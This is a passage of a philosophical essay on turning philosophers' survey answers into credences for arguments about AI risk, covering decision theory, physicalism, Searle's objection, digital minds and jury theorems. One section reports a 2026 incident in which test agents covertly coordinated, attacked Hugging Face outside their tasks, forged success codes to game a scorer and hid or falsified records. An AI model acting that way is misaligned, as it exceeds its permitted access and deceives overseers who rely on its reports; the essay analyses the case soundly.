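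Distant agents can lower the stakes for EDT as well as raise them, which is a reply to the objection that a common scale unfairly favors EDT because EDT counts those agents and CDT doesn't. Suppose a donor faces a 99% reliable predictor, with $10,000 for charity in one box and possibly $20,000 in the other. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives everything to a cause that cancels her donations dollar for dollar. The twin halves EDT's stakes from $9,600 to $4,800, but CDT's stay at $10,000. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare. They see no reason to expect that more people tend to do the opposite of what the donor does than the same, which would make EDT favor taking both boxes.

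A more troubling problem is that the Wager needs very little credence in evidential decision theory when many people face similar choices. MacAskill and colleagues cite an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. If even a small fraction of those people face similar choices, the Wager implies that a person who is 99.9999% sure of CDT should still act against it. In an infinite universe, on the approach that MacAskill and colleagues favor, any credence above zero is enough. Many people would conclude that something is wrong with the method, much as they reject Pascal's argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. The approach to infinite worlds also conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, and its defenders admit that every known way of comparing such worlds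 has serious problems.

Hedging may also lead to a regress. A person who doubts EDT and CDT should presumably doubt the rule for combining them, then any rule for settling that doubt, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that somebody will solve it. One rival rule is to follow whichever theory seems most probable and ignore the stakes. The survey matters again for someone who adopts that rule, because she only needs to know which theory is ahead. If she takes her credences from the philosophers who chose a side in 2020, who split 56 to 44 in favor of taking both boxes, she should take both, however many lives depend on the other choice.

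## Does the case for AI risk need physicalism?

The argument for AI risk requires much less than physicalism. Physicalism seems relevant because a reader who thinks that minds are partly non-physical may doubt that a machine could make plans at all. Newcomb's problem, by contrast, concerns how an AI would choose between plans. If the risk argument did require physicalism, the fact that only 52% of the philosophers who answered in 2020 favored physicalism would be a good reason to lower the estimated risk.

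Suppose a company puts an AI in charge of its business. One claim is that the AI could do what a good manager does, such as forecast sales, negotiate contracts and outbid rivals. A stronger claim is that it could have beliefs and goals in the full sense, so that it would really think a rival was about to cut prices and want to prevent it. A third claim is that the AI could be conscious, meaning it would feel something, such as worry about the rival.

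For an AI to be dangerous to people, only the claim about ability needs to be true. If an AI bought up a town's water because its plans used a lot of it, the residents would be just as thirsty whether or not the AI truly wanted the water or felt anything when it got it.

### What physicalism leaves open

Physicalism doesn't imply any of these claims. Some physicalists are identity theorists, who think that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. If pain is a particular activity of nerve cells, a computer without nerve cells can't be in pain, even though pain is entirely physical. Physicalism also doesn't guarantee that anyone could build a machine with the brain's abilities, because the brain could be entirely physical and still too complicated to reproduce.

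A physicalist who wants to show that machines can have minds needs a further premise, usually functionalism. Functionalists think that what makes something a mental state is what it does, not what it is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is roughly the state that rain normally causes and that leads people who want to stay dry to take an umbrella. A machine with a state that did this would believe that it was raining. But functionalism doesn't imply that anyone will build such a machine, and a philosopher can accept functionalism about beliefs and reject it about consciousness.

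### A non-physicalist who takes the risk seriously

Chalmers, who ran the surveys with Bourget, is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something beyond the physical. Yet he argued in *The Singularity* (2010) that machines far more intelligent than people will exist within centuries unless something such as a war or a deliberate ban prevents it. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

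His main argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, a complex system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves.
3. An emulation of this kind would be a human-level AI.

He then argues that people, and later the machines themselves, would build more intelligent successors.

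None of the premises requires consciousness to be physical. A dualist can accept all of them if she thinks the brain produces behavior mechanically. Chalmers also doesn't assume that the AI would be an ordinary computer. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Chalmers answers that engineers could build artificial systems that use those processes too.

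The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object to the third premise because an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers disagrees, because he thinks that a system with the brain's internal computational structure would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. But his argument doesn't depend on this, because he measures intelligence entirely by behavior, and he points out that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He expects disaster if a powerful machine has the wrong values, even if those values include no ill will. For example, if the machine valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he would not expect people to survive in the long run.

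Some commentators replied that intelligence is more than processing information, and one of them, Susan Greenfield, emphasized understanding. In a follow-up also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that the argument still works if "intelligence" means understanding. This answer is less convincing than his appeal to behavior, because Searle disputes that an emulated brain would understand anything. The behavioral version of the argument is enough for estimating danger.

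One kind of non-physicalism does threaten the argument. If a non-physical soul influences what the brain does, and no machine can reproduce its effects, then human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but doesn't consider the matter settled. The survey question on physicalism doesn't separate people who hold this view from dualists like him.

Treating physicalism as a premise can substantially change the estimated risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if machines can match human abilities and zero if they can't. Among philosophers who took a side in 2020, 62% were physicalists. Someone who treated physicalism as a premise and used that share as her credence would lower the risk to 6.2%. Suppose instead that she thinks non-physicalism, if true, leaves a 20% chance (an invented number) that a non-physical process gives people abilities no machine can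 match. With a 38% credence in non-physicalism, she would lower the risk only to about 9.2%.

### Searle's objection

In "What Your Computer Can't Know", a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argues that a machine could set out to destroy us only if it had real motives, that real motives require consciousness, and that computers are not conscious. He concludes that there is no real danger of superintelligent computers killing us "all by themselves", because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the review at length and replies to it in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015).

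According to Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle regards consciousness as a natural phenomenon. He thinks a silicon machine might have it, though nobody knows how to build one that does. So someone can believe that nature, rather than a soul, produces minds and still deny that present computers have them.

He accepts that people can misuse computers, and he finds it easy to imagine a conscious programmer building robots to kill every human they recognize. This concession weakens his argument. If a robot can kill without motives of its own because someone programmed it to, it can also do so because someone made a mistake in programming it. The programmer's intention affects who is to blame, but not what the robot can do. People who worry about AI risk mostly have mistakes of this kind in mind. MIRI gives a small example from 2012, when faulty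 trading software with no motives of its own made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI also quotes, explains how a more capable system could do harm without malice. A system that optimizes some quantities will often push others to extreme values if its objective doesn't include them. For example, a system that maximizes a factory's output might fill the river with waste if its objective didn't include keeping the river clean. A system that planned better would be better at finding such solutions.

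Searle could reply that planning requires consciousness. He says that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, didn't literally play chess, because it wasn't conscious of anything. If this is a point about the word "play", it doesn't make the machine any less dangerous. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue could crush him. He would care how good Deep Blue's moves were, whether or not it was really playing.

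Searle's remark would matter more if it meant that an unconscious machine can't do what a conscious planner does. Deep Blue is a counterexample in chess, but the claim might be true of broader planning, and MIRI concedes that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule that out. But if human-level planning requires consciousness, any machine that could do it would be conscious, and Searle would lose his reason for denying that it had motives. His argument is therefore reassuring only if machines never become able to plan at that level.

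A better reason to care whether a machine's goals are real is that merely apparent goals might be fragile. A thermostat behaves as if it wants the room to be warm, but if you put a candle under it, it will leave the room freezing. If the apparent goals of AI systems were equally fragile, they might break down long before a system could take power from anyone. But people can study how fragile they are by looking at how the systems behave in new situations, without a theory of what minds are.

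### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, on exploiting software flaws. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, and it unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

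METR thinks the attack's main aim was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that agents could get passing scores on tasks they couldn't do. Its explanation doesn't involve hatred of anyone. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the others.

The most interesting evidence about the agents' beliefs is a mistake they made. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that served as proof of success. But they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any code obtained in the wrong way, so they put great effort into disguising how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up that check. We attribute beliefs to people for the same reason, when their behavior fits the world as they take it to be rather than as it is. A functionalist might say that the agents had a false belief, and Searle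 would say that they only behaved as if they had one, but both would make the same predictions about what the agents would do next.

The case is strong evidence that present systems can pursue an outcome their developers don't want for days, changing methods along the way, which a thermostat can't do. It is much weaker evidence of anything more, such as emotions, moral character or lasting goals. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the others, but a model trained on human writing can produce an exclamation without being excited. Another agent called the operation malicious and took no part, and a reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report suggests honoring such "virtuous agents". But the refusal is no better evidence of a conscience than the attack is of malice. The agents may also have had no goal that outlasted the test.

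METR's evidence has limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They used AI agents for much of their analysis of about 1,300 long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents being studied had falsified parts of their own records, but only on a small scale. The messages the studied agents left for each other are a separate source for the main events.

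### What philosophers thought about machine minds

Several questions in the 2020 survey are closer to this debate than the one on physicalism. One is about the Chinese room, Searle's thought experiment in *Minds Brains Programs* against the idea that running a program is enough for understanding. He imagines himself following rules for manipulating symbols to answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would, without knowing a word of the language. Another is whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, the problem of explaining why physical processes come with any experience at all.

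The table gives the results from PhilPapers. About 1,000 to 1,100 people answered each question.

| Claim | Accept or lean toward (%) | Reject or favor the opposite answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese room understands | 17.9 | 67.1 |
| There is a hard problem of consciousness | 62.4 | 29.8 |
| Some current AI systems (in 2020) are conscious | 3.4 | 82.4 |
| Some future AI systems are conscious | 39.2 | 26.8 |
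| A person survives if a digital emulation replaces her brain | 27.5 | 54.2 |

The thought experiment assumes that the room's answers in Chinese are perfect. The 67.1% of surveyed philosophers who say that the room doesn't understand are denying that excellent performance guarantees a mind, and they may still think that excellent performance is possible. Their answer therefore doesn't show that they doubt AI could ever be dangerous.

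Most respondents who deny that the Chinese room understands don't seem to rule out machine minds in general. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 40% of them would have denied that the room understands without rejecting consciousness in future AI. Slightly more respondents attributed consciousness to future AI systems than to flies, which 34.5% thought were conscious.

On theories of consciousness, 33.0% favored functionalism, 22.0% dualism and 13.3% identity theory. Even if every functionalist were a physicalist, over a third of physicalists would have to hold some other view of consciousness, so the share who accept physicalism is a poor substitute for the share who accept functionalism. Functionalism isn't an exact guide to opinions about AI either, because more people accepted consciousness in future AI than accepted functionalism. Some who accepted AI consciousness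 must therefore have held other theories. Chalmers, for example, thinks there is a hard problem of consciousness but also expects a digital copy of a brain to be conscious.

The survey closed two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 3.4% does not cover systems that can hold a long conversation or coordinate an attack. Some of the 39.2% may have been thinking of such systems, which were still "future AI systems" in 2020, and others of machines centuries away. The answers on the Chinese room are probably less dated, because Searle's example already involved a program that could converse perfectly.

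### Where consciousness does matter

If an AI system can suffer, people can wrong it, and some safety measures might do so. Chalmers recommends testing early AI systems inside a simulated world, where they can't act directly on ours. But he adds that switching off the simulation might be a form of genocide if the systems in it were conscious, and suggests slowing it down instead. Consciousness could therefore affect the danger to people indirectly, because developers who believed a system was conscious might hesitate to shut it down, even if they were wrong.

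Whether machines would be conscious also affects how bad it would be if they replaced people. Suppose someone cares only about conscious lives and thinks that a future of happy machines would be half as good as a human one. If her credence that the machines would be conscious is 0.4, she should value the machine future at 20% of the human one, and if it is 0.9, at 45%. These numbers assume that conscious machines would be happy, and a future in which they suffered would be worse than an empty one.

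The question about emulation matters if people are to become machines themselves. Chalmers describes four possible places for humanity in a world of superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people enhance their brains or move their minds onto computers. But 54.2% of the philosophers who answered thought that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death. If they are right, nobody would survive if everyone uploaded, though the emulations might still be conscious.

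Caviola and Saad (2025) asked directly about such minds in a more recent survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025, they questioned 67 people, including 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only those with roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare or more.

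The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will create one. The median probability of this happening was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Supporters argued that engineers might replace a brain with artificial parts one at a time without changing how it works, and that it would be strange if experience disappeared while thought continued. Sceptics answered that experience might require living tissue. Participants disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall, though opinion leaned slightly toward good. Most doubted that a computer could have any welfare without experience, but Caviola and Saad think participants may have underrated the arguments that it could.

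The 90% is a typical participant's credence, so it isn't comparable with the 39.2% of philosophers who accepted consciousness in future AI. It is fairer to compare that 39.2% with the 88% of participants (58 of 66) who thought the creation of a digital mind at least 50% likely. The gap is still large, though part of it may be due to five years of progress in AI, and part to the third of philosophers who neither accepted nor rejected the claim. Caviola and Saad also recruited largely through digital minds groups and AI safety and policy organizations, and they warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters,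 too few to show much.

Caviola and Saad recommend also consulting a 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and others, which had a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers. The median researcher in that survey expected a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050, the same year as in the smaller survey. The median member of the American public gave that year too. The agreement could mean that the estimate is sound, or that knowing how AI works is little help in predicting when it will be conscious.

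## Can a share of philosophers be turned into a credence?

Bourget and Chalmers describe three possible uses for a survey of philosophers. It could give historians a record of what philosophers believed, correct philosophers who are wrong about what their colleagues think, and, if philosophy tends to converge on the truth, be some guide to which views are true. They claim only the first two uses, because they don't think it is clear that philosophy converges. After the 2009 survey, they had written more bluntly that votes are "likely to be a poor guide to philosophical truth."

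Other philosophers are more hopeful about their field. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 42% of those who answered thought there was a lot of progress in philosophy, 47% a little, and 4% none. But philosophers can make progress without converging, by finding better arguments for both sides of a dispute. We also can't use their answers to settle whether philosophers are reliable, because they would be vouching for themselves.

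A reader who wants to use the survey anyway could take the share of philosophers who accept a premise as her credence in it, or she could start from her own credence and adjust it in response to their answers. The two methods can give very different results.

### Averaging opinions

About 70% of the philosophers who took a side in 2020 favored moral realism, so a reader who adopts that share as her credence has a credence of 0.7 in realism. She is averaging their opinions with equal weight, counting each philosopher who accepts realism as 1 and each who rejects it as 0.

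PhilPapers uses a finer scale to track changes of opinion. A philosopher scores 100 for a position she accepts, 75 for one she leans toward, 50 if she is neutral, 25 if she leans toward a rival, and 0 if she rejects the position. Among philosophers who took a side or were neutral about moral motivation in 2009, internalism averages about 52 on this scale. Of those who took a side, 54% favored internalism, so allowing for how firmly people held their views brings the result slightly closer to an even split.

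The problem with either average is that a view held by 40% of philosophers doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being true. Suppose ten doctors examine an injured wrist, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Four think it is broken and six think it isn't. If the probability of a break was 50% before the examination, it is now about 1%, because doctors that good would very rarely produce a majority for the wrong answer. If the doctors were only guessing, the same 40% share would leave the probability at 50%.

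Averaging would work if, among all the philosophical claims that 40% of philosophers accept, about 40% were true. Nobody can check this, and we have no particular reason to expect it.

The share who accept a claim also differs from philosophers' average credence in it. Suppose 40% of philosophers accept a claim and the rest reject it. The first group's credences could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and the second group's anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The average could therefore be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

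Even if a survey recorded exact credences, the right way to combine them would depend on how much evidence the respondents shared. Suppose two people each start with a credence of 0.5 that a river will flood. One then sees a rain gauge, the other sees a report from upstream, and each moves to 0.8. Someone who had both pieces of evidence, and thought them independent, would have a credence of about 0.94, which is higher than the average of 0.8. If both people had seen only the same rain gauge, 0.8 would be right. Philosophers mostly work from the same published arguments, so they are closer to the second case. This is the best defense of averaging, but it supports averaging philosophers' credences rather than counting how many of them accept a view.

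When an argument has several premises, the result can also depend on whether credences are averaged before or after the premises are combined. Suppose one philosopher gives each of two independent premises a credence of 0.9, and another gives each 0.1. Their credences that both premises are true are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. But averaging their credences in each premise first gives 0.5 for each, and multiplying these gives 0.25. A reader who averages philosophers' views one premise at a time may end up with a credence in the conclusion far from the philosophers' own average.

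### Treating the answers as evidence

The alternative is to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the survey answers would be if the premise were true than if it were false. A reader expresses her prior credence, the one she had before seeing the survey, as odds and multiplies them by this ratio. For example, a credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. A likelihood ratio of 2 changes the odds to 2 to 4, which is a credence of about 0.33.

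People often reason like this without numbers. In *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a writer who would take one box sees from a survey that most philosophers who take a side disagree, and treats this as a reason to reconsider without simply adopting the majority view.

The best-known way to calculate a likelihood ratio from votes comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers, where each person is more likely than not to be right and the votes are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows.

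The same assumptions let a reader use a vote as evidence about the truth. Suppose each philosopher is right with probability *p*, and *h* of them favor realism while *k* oppose it. If realism is true, the probability of those answers is *p*<sup>*h*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, because *h* were right and *k* were wrong. If realism is false, the probability is (1 − *p*)<sup>*h*</sup>*p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*h* − *k*</sup>.

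In Condorcet's model, the vote counts affect the result only through the lead, *h* − *k*. A lead of 24 is equally strong evidence whether 24 people agree unanimously or 1,148 people split 586 to 562. Christian List examines this odd feature in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*.

The table applies the formula to the 2020 counts, assuming that each philosopher is right 51% of the time. That figure is invented and only slightly better than chance. The last two columns give the results if the lead is divided by 100.

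| Position in the lead | Lead | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 50% | Ratio with a hundredth of the lead | Credence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 618 | 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | over 99.99% | 1.28 | 56% |
| Physicalism | 344 | 950,000 | over 99.99% | 1.15 | 53% |
| Two boxes | 84 | 29 | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |
| Motivational internalism | 24 | 2.6 | 72% | 1.01 | 50% |

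If the model counted the full leads in the survey, someone who was 80% confident in one-boxing would have to drop to about 12%. Someone who gave moral realism a one in a million chance of being true would have to become almost certain of it. No survey of philosophers could justify that, so something in the model must be wrong.

### Why the full lead counts for too much

The model doesn't fit the answers. With independent philosophers who are right 51% of the time, it predicts that about 773 of the 1,516 who took a side would favor realism if realism is true, and about 743 if it is false. The actual number was 1,067, about 15 standard deviations above even the higher prediction, so the enormous ratio comes from comparing two explanations that both fit the data badly.

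The model also assumes that philosophers are equally good at recognizing realism when it is true and anti-realism when it is true. But something unrelated to the truth might incline people toward realism, such as how they learned to talk about right and wrong as children. A large majority is evidence for a view only if it is larger than we would expect if the view were false. Suppose a philosopher has a 70% chance of favoring realism if it is true and a 69% chance if it is false. The 2020 answers then give a ratio of only about 1.9, even if every answer is independent. If the chances are 72% and 71%, the ratio is about 0.4, and the answers count against realism, because fewer philosophers favored it than we would expect under either hypothesis.

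The assumption of independence is even less realistic. Philosophers learn from the same teachers, read the same texts and have similar intuitions about the same thought experiments. A subtle mistake in a famous argument for realism could mislead hundreds of them at once.

In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) studies this problem with a model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise relies on her own judgment. For philosophers, the leader could stand for an influential book or a widely shared intuition. Suppose voters copy the leader 5% of the time and are right 51% of the time when they judge for themselves. When the leader is wrong, each voter has only a 48.5% chance of being right (0.95 × 51%), so the majority of a large enough group will almost certainly be wrong. When the leader is right, the majority will almost certainly be right. The majority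 of a large group is therefore about as reliable as the leader, and adding more voters doesn't change this.

Karge gives a threshold for how often voters can copy the leader. Below it, adding voters is still sure to make the majority reliable, however bad the leader is. For voters who are right 51% of the time, the threshold is about 2%. When the leader is as reliable as the voters, the correlation between two voters' answers is the square of the probability of copying, so the threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0004. Philosophers' answers are surely more correlated than that. To produce a 70% majority in this model, about 40% of philosophers would have to copy the leader. The majority for realism would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, the same as the opinion of one person who is right 51% of the time.

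*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives an example without a leader. In each election, every voter has the same chance of choosing the better candidate, but that chance varies between elections and is equally likely to be anything from some low value up to 100%. If the low value is 2%, each voter is right 51% of the time. A majority vote is right little more than 51% of the time, however many people vote, because in almost half of the elections each voter is more likely to choose the worse candidate. If philosophy were like this, a 70% majority for realism would be no evidence for it, because evidence that leads 70% of people to the truth would be no more common than evidence that leads 70% of them away from it.

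Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors, and often expert panels, respond to a single body of evidence. If someone has planted a fingerprint, having more jurors study it won't reveal the truth, and the most careful jurors may be the most misled. Similarly, even perfect agreement among philosophers could show only what the available arguments support. If those arguments point to the truth 60% of the time, a unanimous profession would provide a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5 (0.6/0.4), enough to move a reader from 50% to 60%.

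Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' competence and their independence are in basic tension. This seems especially true of philosophy, where becoming competent largely means studying what everyone else has studied. People who had never read any metaethics might be more independent than metaethicists, but few readers would trust their majority view more.

### How much should the lead count for?

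Counting only a hundredth of the lead is a crude way to allow for shared influences. It reduces the ratio for realism from about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> to about 1.3. A reader who started at 50% would then move to about 56%, and one who started at 20% would move to about 24%, whereas averaging would put both at 70%.

The fraction of a hundredth is invented, but a standard formula gives the correlation that would justify it. If every pair of answers has a correlation of *r*, then *n* answers carry roughly as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The 1,516 philosophers who took a side on realism would be worth about 15 independent philosophers if *r* were about 0.065. In the opinion leader model, that corresponds to copying the leader about a quarter of the time. A weak tendency to err together is therefore enough to justify a hundredth, because it affects every pair.

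The relevant correlation is how far philosophers' answers would still go together once the truth is fixed. It is hard to measure because nobody can fix the truth about moral realism and have the profession form its views again. Counting a tenth of the lead would take a reader from 50% to 92%, while counting a thousandth would take her only to 50.6%. The result also depends on how reliable philosophers are assumed to be. If they were right 60% of the time, counting a hundredth of the lead would be enough to reach about 92%. These assumptions affect the result far more than another few hundred responses would.

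The review *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that groups with the same correlations between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. It also describes Ladha's 1992 finding that a majority can become more accurate if groups of voters tend to err in opposite directions. Rival philosophical traditions might make different mistakes, but few of their members took part in the survey, so it probably gains little from this.

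Correlated votes can still lead to the truth if the average correlation between voters becomes very weak as the group grows. That could happen if philosophers influenced only a few close colleagues, but not if everyone relied on the same few thought experiments, because each new philosopher could then be making the same mistake.

### If philosophers do worse than a coin

All the ratios in the table assume that philosophers are right more often than not. If they were right 49% of the time, every ratio would favor the less popular view instead. Realism's 618-person lead would then count against it by a factor of about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>. If only a hundredth of the lead were counted, the factor would be about 1.3, which would lower a credence of 50% to about 44%.

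Intelligent, well-trained people can do worse than chance when their shared evidence is misleading. A survey of European astronomers in 1500 would have found that a large majority thought the Sun went round the Earth, and surveying more of them would not have made that majority better evidence. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that if someone picks an endless sequence of independent voters arbitrarily, with no reason to think them competent, the majority will almost surely fail to become reliable in the way Condorcet's theorem describes. Giving more weight to better reasoners can restore the result, but only if we can identify them.

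A reader may have no fixed opinion about how reliable philosophers are. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat the voters' reliability as unknown and use the vote as evidence about it. The number of voters then matters as well as the lead. Suppose a reader thinks philosophers could equally well be right anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time. If their answers are independent, internalism's lead of 24 among 1,148 people gives a ratio of only about 3, because a nearly even split suggests that the voters can't tell which answer is right. The same lead among 100 people would be a 62 to 38 split, which suggests that they can, and the ratio would be about 120.

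That reader assumed that philosophers are at least as reliable as a coin flip. If she instead thought any reliability from 0% to 100% equally likely, the ratio would be exactly 1 however lopsided the vote, because the same vote would be just as likely if the premise were false and philosophers were usually wrong as if it were true and they were usually right. The survey can therefore support a premise only for someone who already has some reason to trust philosophers about it.

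If philosophers split evenly, averaging gives the reader a credence of 0.5, whatever she thought before. Under Condorcet's model, a tie has a ratio of 1, so her credence doesn't change. Suppose she has examined the arguments for internalism and has a credence of 0.2 in it. Averaging the philosophers who took a side would raise this to 0.51, but counting a hundredth of internalism's 24-person lead would leave it at about 0.2. Conciliationists, who think disagreement among equally well-placed people should move each toward the others, may want her to move further, but Condorcet's calculation doesn't require it.

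### Philosophers who took neither side

The result of averaging depends on who is counted, so two-boxing's share can be 23%, 39% or 56%. Condorcet's formula avoids this problem because it uses the lead rather than the share, and two-boxing leads by 84 people on any of these counts. But the formula ignores everyone who took neither side, and some of their answers are informative.

A reader can leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue, but not those who were undecided. An undecided answer doesn't favor either side, but it may be evidence that the arguments are inconclusive and that those who did choose are less reliable than they seem. In the PhilPapers surveys, the undecided share on moral motivation rose from 6.0% in 2009 to 9.7% in 2020 in comparable departments. If a reader responded to such answers by lowering her estimate of philosophers' reliability from 51% to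 50.5%, each ratio in the table would fall to about its square root. The ratio for two-boxing would fall from 29 to about 5, even with the full lead.

"Too unclear to answer" responses are mainly a warning that people who chose the same position may not agree with each other. About 90 respondents chose this option for moral motivation in 2020. The convergence argument works only if internalism holds for every possible agent, which conditional internalists deny. If just 13 of the 586 internalists rejected this universal version, along with all the externalists, it would be rejected by 575 to 573. The PhilPapers scale scores "too unclear" as 50, as if the respondent had a 50% credence in each position, but a philosopher who finds a question unclear may have no credence in either answer.

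Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct answer as the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. Philosophers who think there is no fact of the matter reject that assumption. If neither internalism nor externalism is correct, there is no correct answer for a majority to favor. But the convergence argument needs internalism to be true, so these philosophers reject one of its premises, just as externalists do. In 2020, 24 people said there was no fact of the matter about moral motivation, and internalism led externalism by the same number. If they are counted against internalism, there are 586 people on each side.

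## Should specialists' answers count for more?

Condorcet's model treats all philosophers as equally reliable, but someone who has written about Newcomb's problem for twenty years presumably understands it better than a historian of philosophy who last read about it as a student. The model can allow for such differences. An independent vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), while one from someone who is right 51% of the time multiplies them by only about 1.04, so it takes about ten of the less reliable voters to match one of the more reliable. These percentages are invented, and the PhilPapers surveys don't measure reliability. A reader who wants to give a specialist's answer ten times the weight needs some other reason to think that specialists are better judges.

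### How the specialists answered

Of the four questions, specialists differ most from respondents overall on Newcomb's problem. In 2020, 48 specialists in decision theory, the study of rational choice, answered it. About 35 of them (73%) would take both boxes and 10 (21%) would take one. Among all respondents who gave an answer, 39% would take both boxes and 31% would take one.

The table compares specialists with all philosophers on each question. Except in the row marked "full survey", the figures come from the higher-ranked departments that Bourget and Chalmers used for comparison with 2009. The figures leave out people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue. The margin of error applies to the first figure for specialists and assumes that those who answered are a random sample of their field.

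| Question | Specialists | Specialists' answers (%) | All philosophers' answers (%) | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism / anti-realism | 94 metaethicists | 68 / 22 | 62 / 27 | 9 |
| Internalism / externalism | 92 metaethicists | 35 / 47 | 38 / 42 | 10 |
| Two boxes / one box | 22 decision theorists | 73 / 23 | 43 / 28 | 19 |
| Two boxes / one box (full survey) | 48 decision theorists | 73 / 21 | 39 / 31 | 13 |
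| Physicalism / non-physicalism | 135 philosophers of mind | 60 / 26 | 59 / 27 | 8 |

Only the gap on Newcomb's problem is larger than the margin of error. If decision theorists were evenly divided, a split as lopsided as 35 to 10 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand samples. A sample of 48 is therefore large enough to show that most decision theorists favor taking both boxes, but too small to show whether the true share is closer to 60% or 85%.

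Bourget and Chalmers also list the questions on which specialists in the full survey differed from other philosophers by more than chance would usually produce, counting only people who took a side. The list includes Newcomb's problem, where 23% of decision theorists and 46% of other philosophers took one box, and physicalism, which 67% of philosophers of mind and 61% of others accepted. The physicalism gap could be a fluke, because testing about a hundred questions should produce a few false alarms, and the gap almost disappears in the higher-ranked departments.

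Moral realism and moral motivation are not on the list. Metaethicists may still differ from other philosophers on these questions, but probably by less than ten points, since the list includes a gap of only six points on cognitivism.

Metaethicists differ from their colleagues on the more detailed question about morality. They are more likely to choose non-naturalism (39% against 29%) and expressivism (16% against 11%), the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than report facts. They are less likely to choose constructivism (18% against 25%). Metaethicists who call themselves realists may therefore be somewhat more likely to mean robust realism, the kind the convergence argument depends on.

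Using metaethicists' answers instead of all philosophers' would hardly change that argument, because metaethicists are slightly more likely to accept realism and slightly less likely to accept internalism. In the higher-ranked departments, about 70% of the philosophers who took a side are realists and 47.5% are internalists. If the two views are independent, 33% hold both. The corresponding figures for metaethicists are 76%, 43% and 32%.

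The choice of specialty can matter more than the choice between specialists and everyone else. On moral motivation, applied ethicists favor internalism by 53% to 37%, while normative ethicists, who study general theories of right and wrong, favor externalism by 51% to 34%. A reader could argue for consulting either group, though only 57 applied ethicists answered. Expert opinion on machine minds also differs among philosophers who work closely with the sciences of the mind. Of the 73 philosophers of cognitive science, 78% are physicalists, compared with 60% of philosophers of mind. In the full survey, 40% of the philosophers of cognitive science who took a side said that Searle's Chinese room understands, about twice the share among other philosophers.

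### Does study change minds, or do people choose a field that suits their views?

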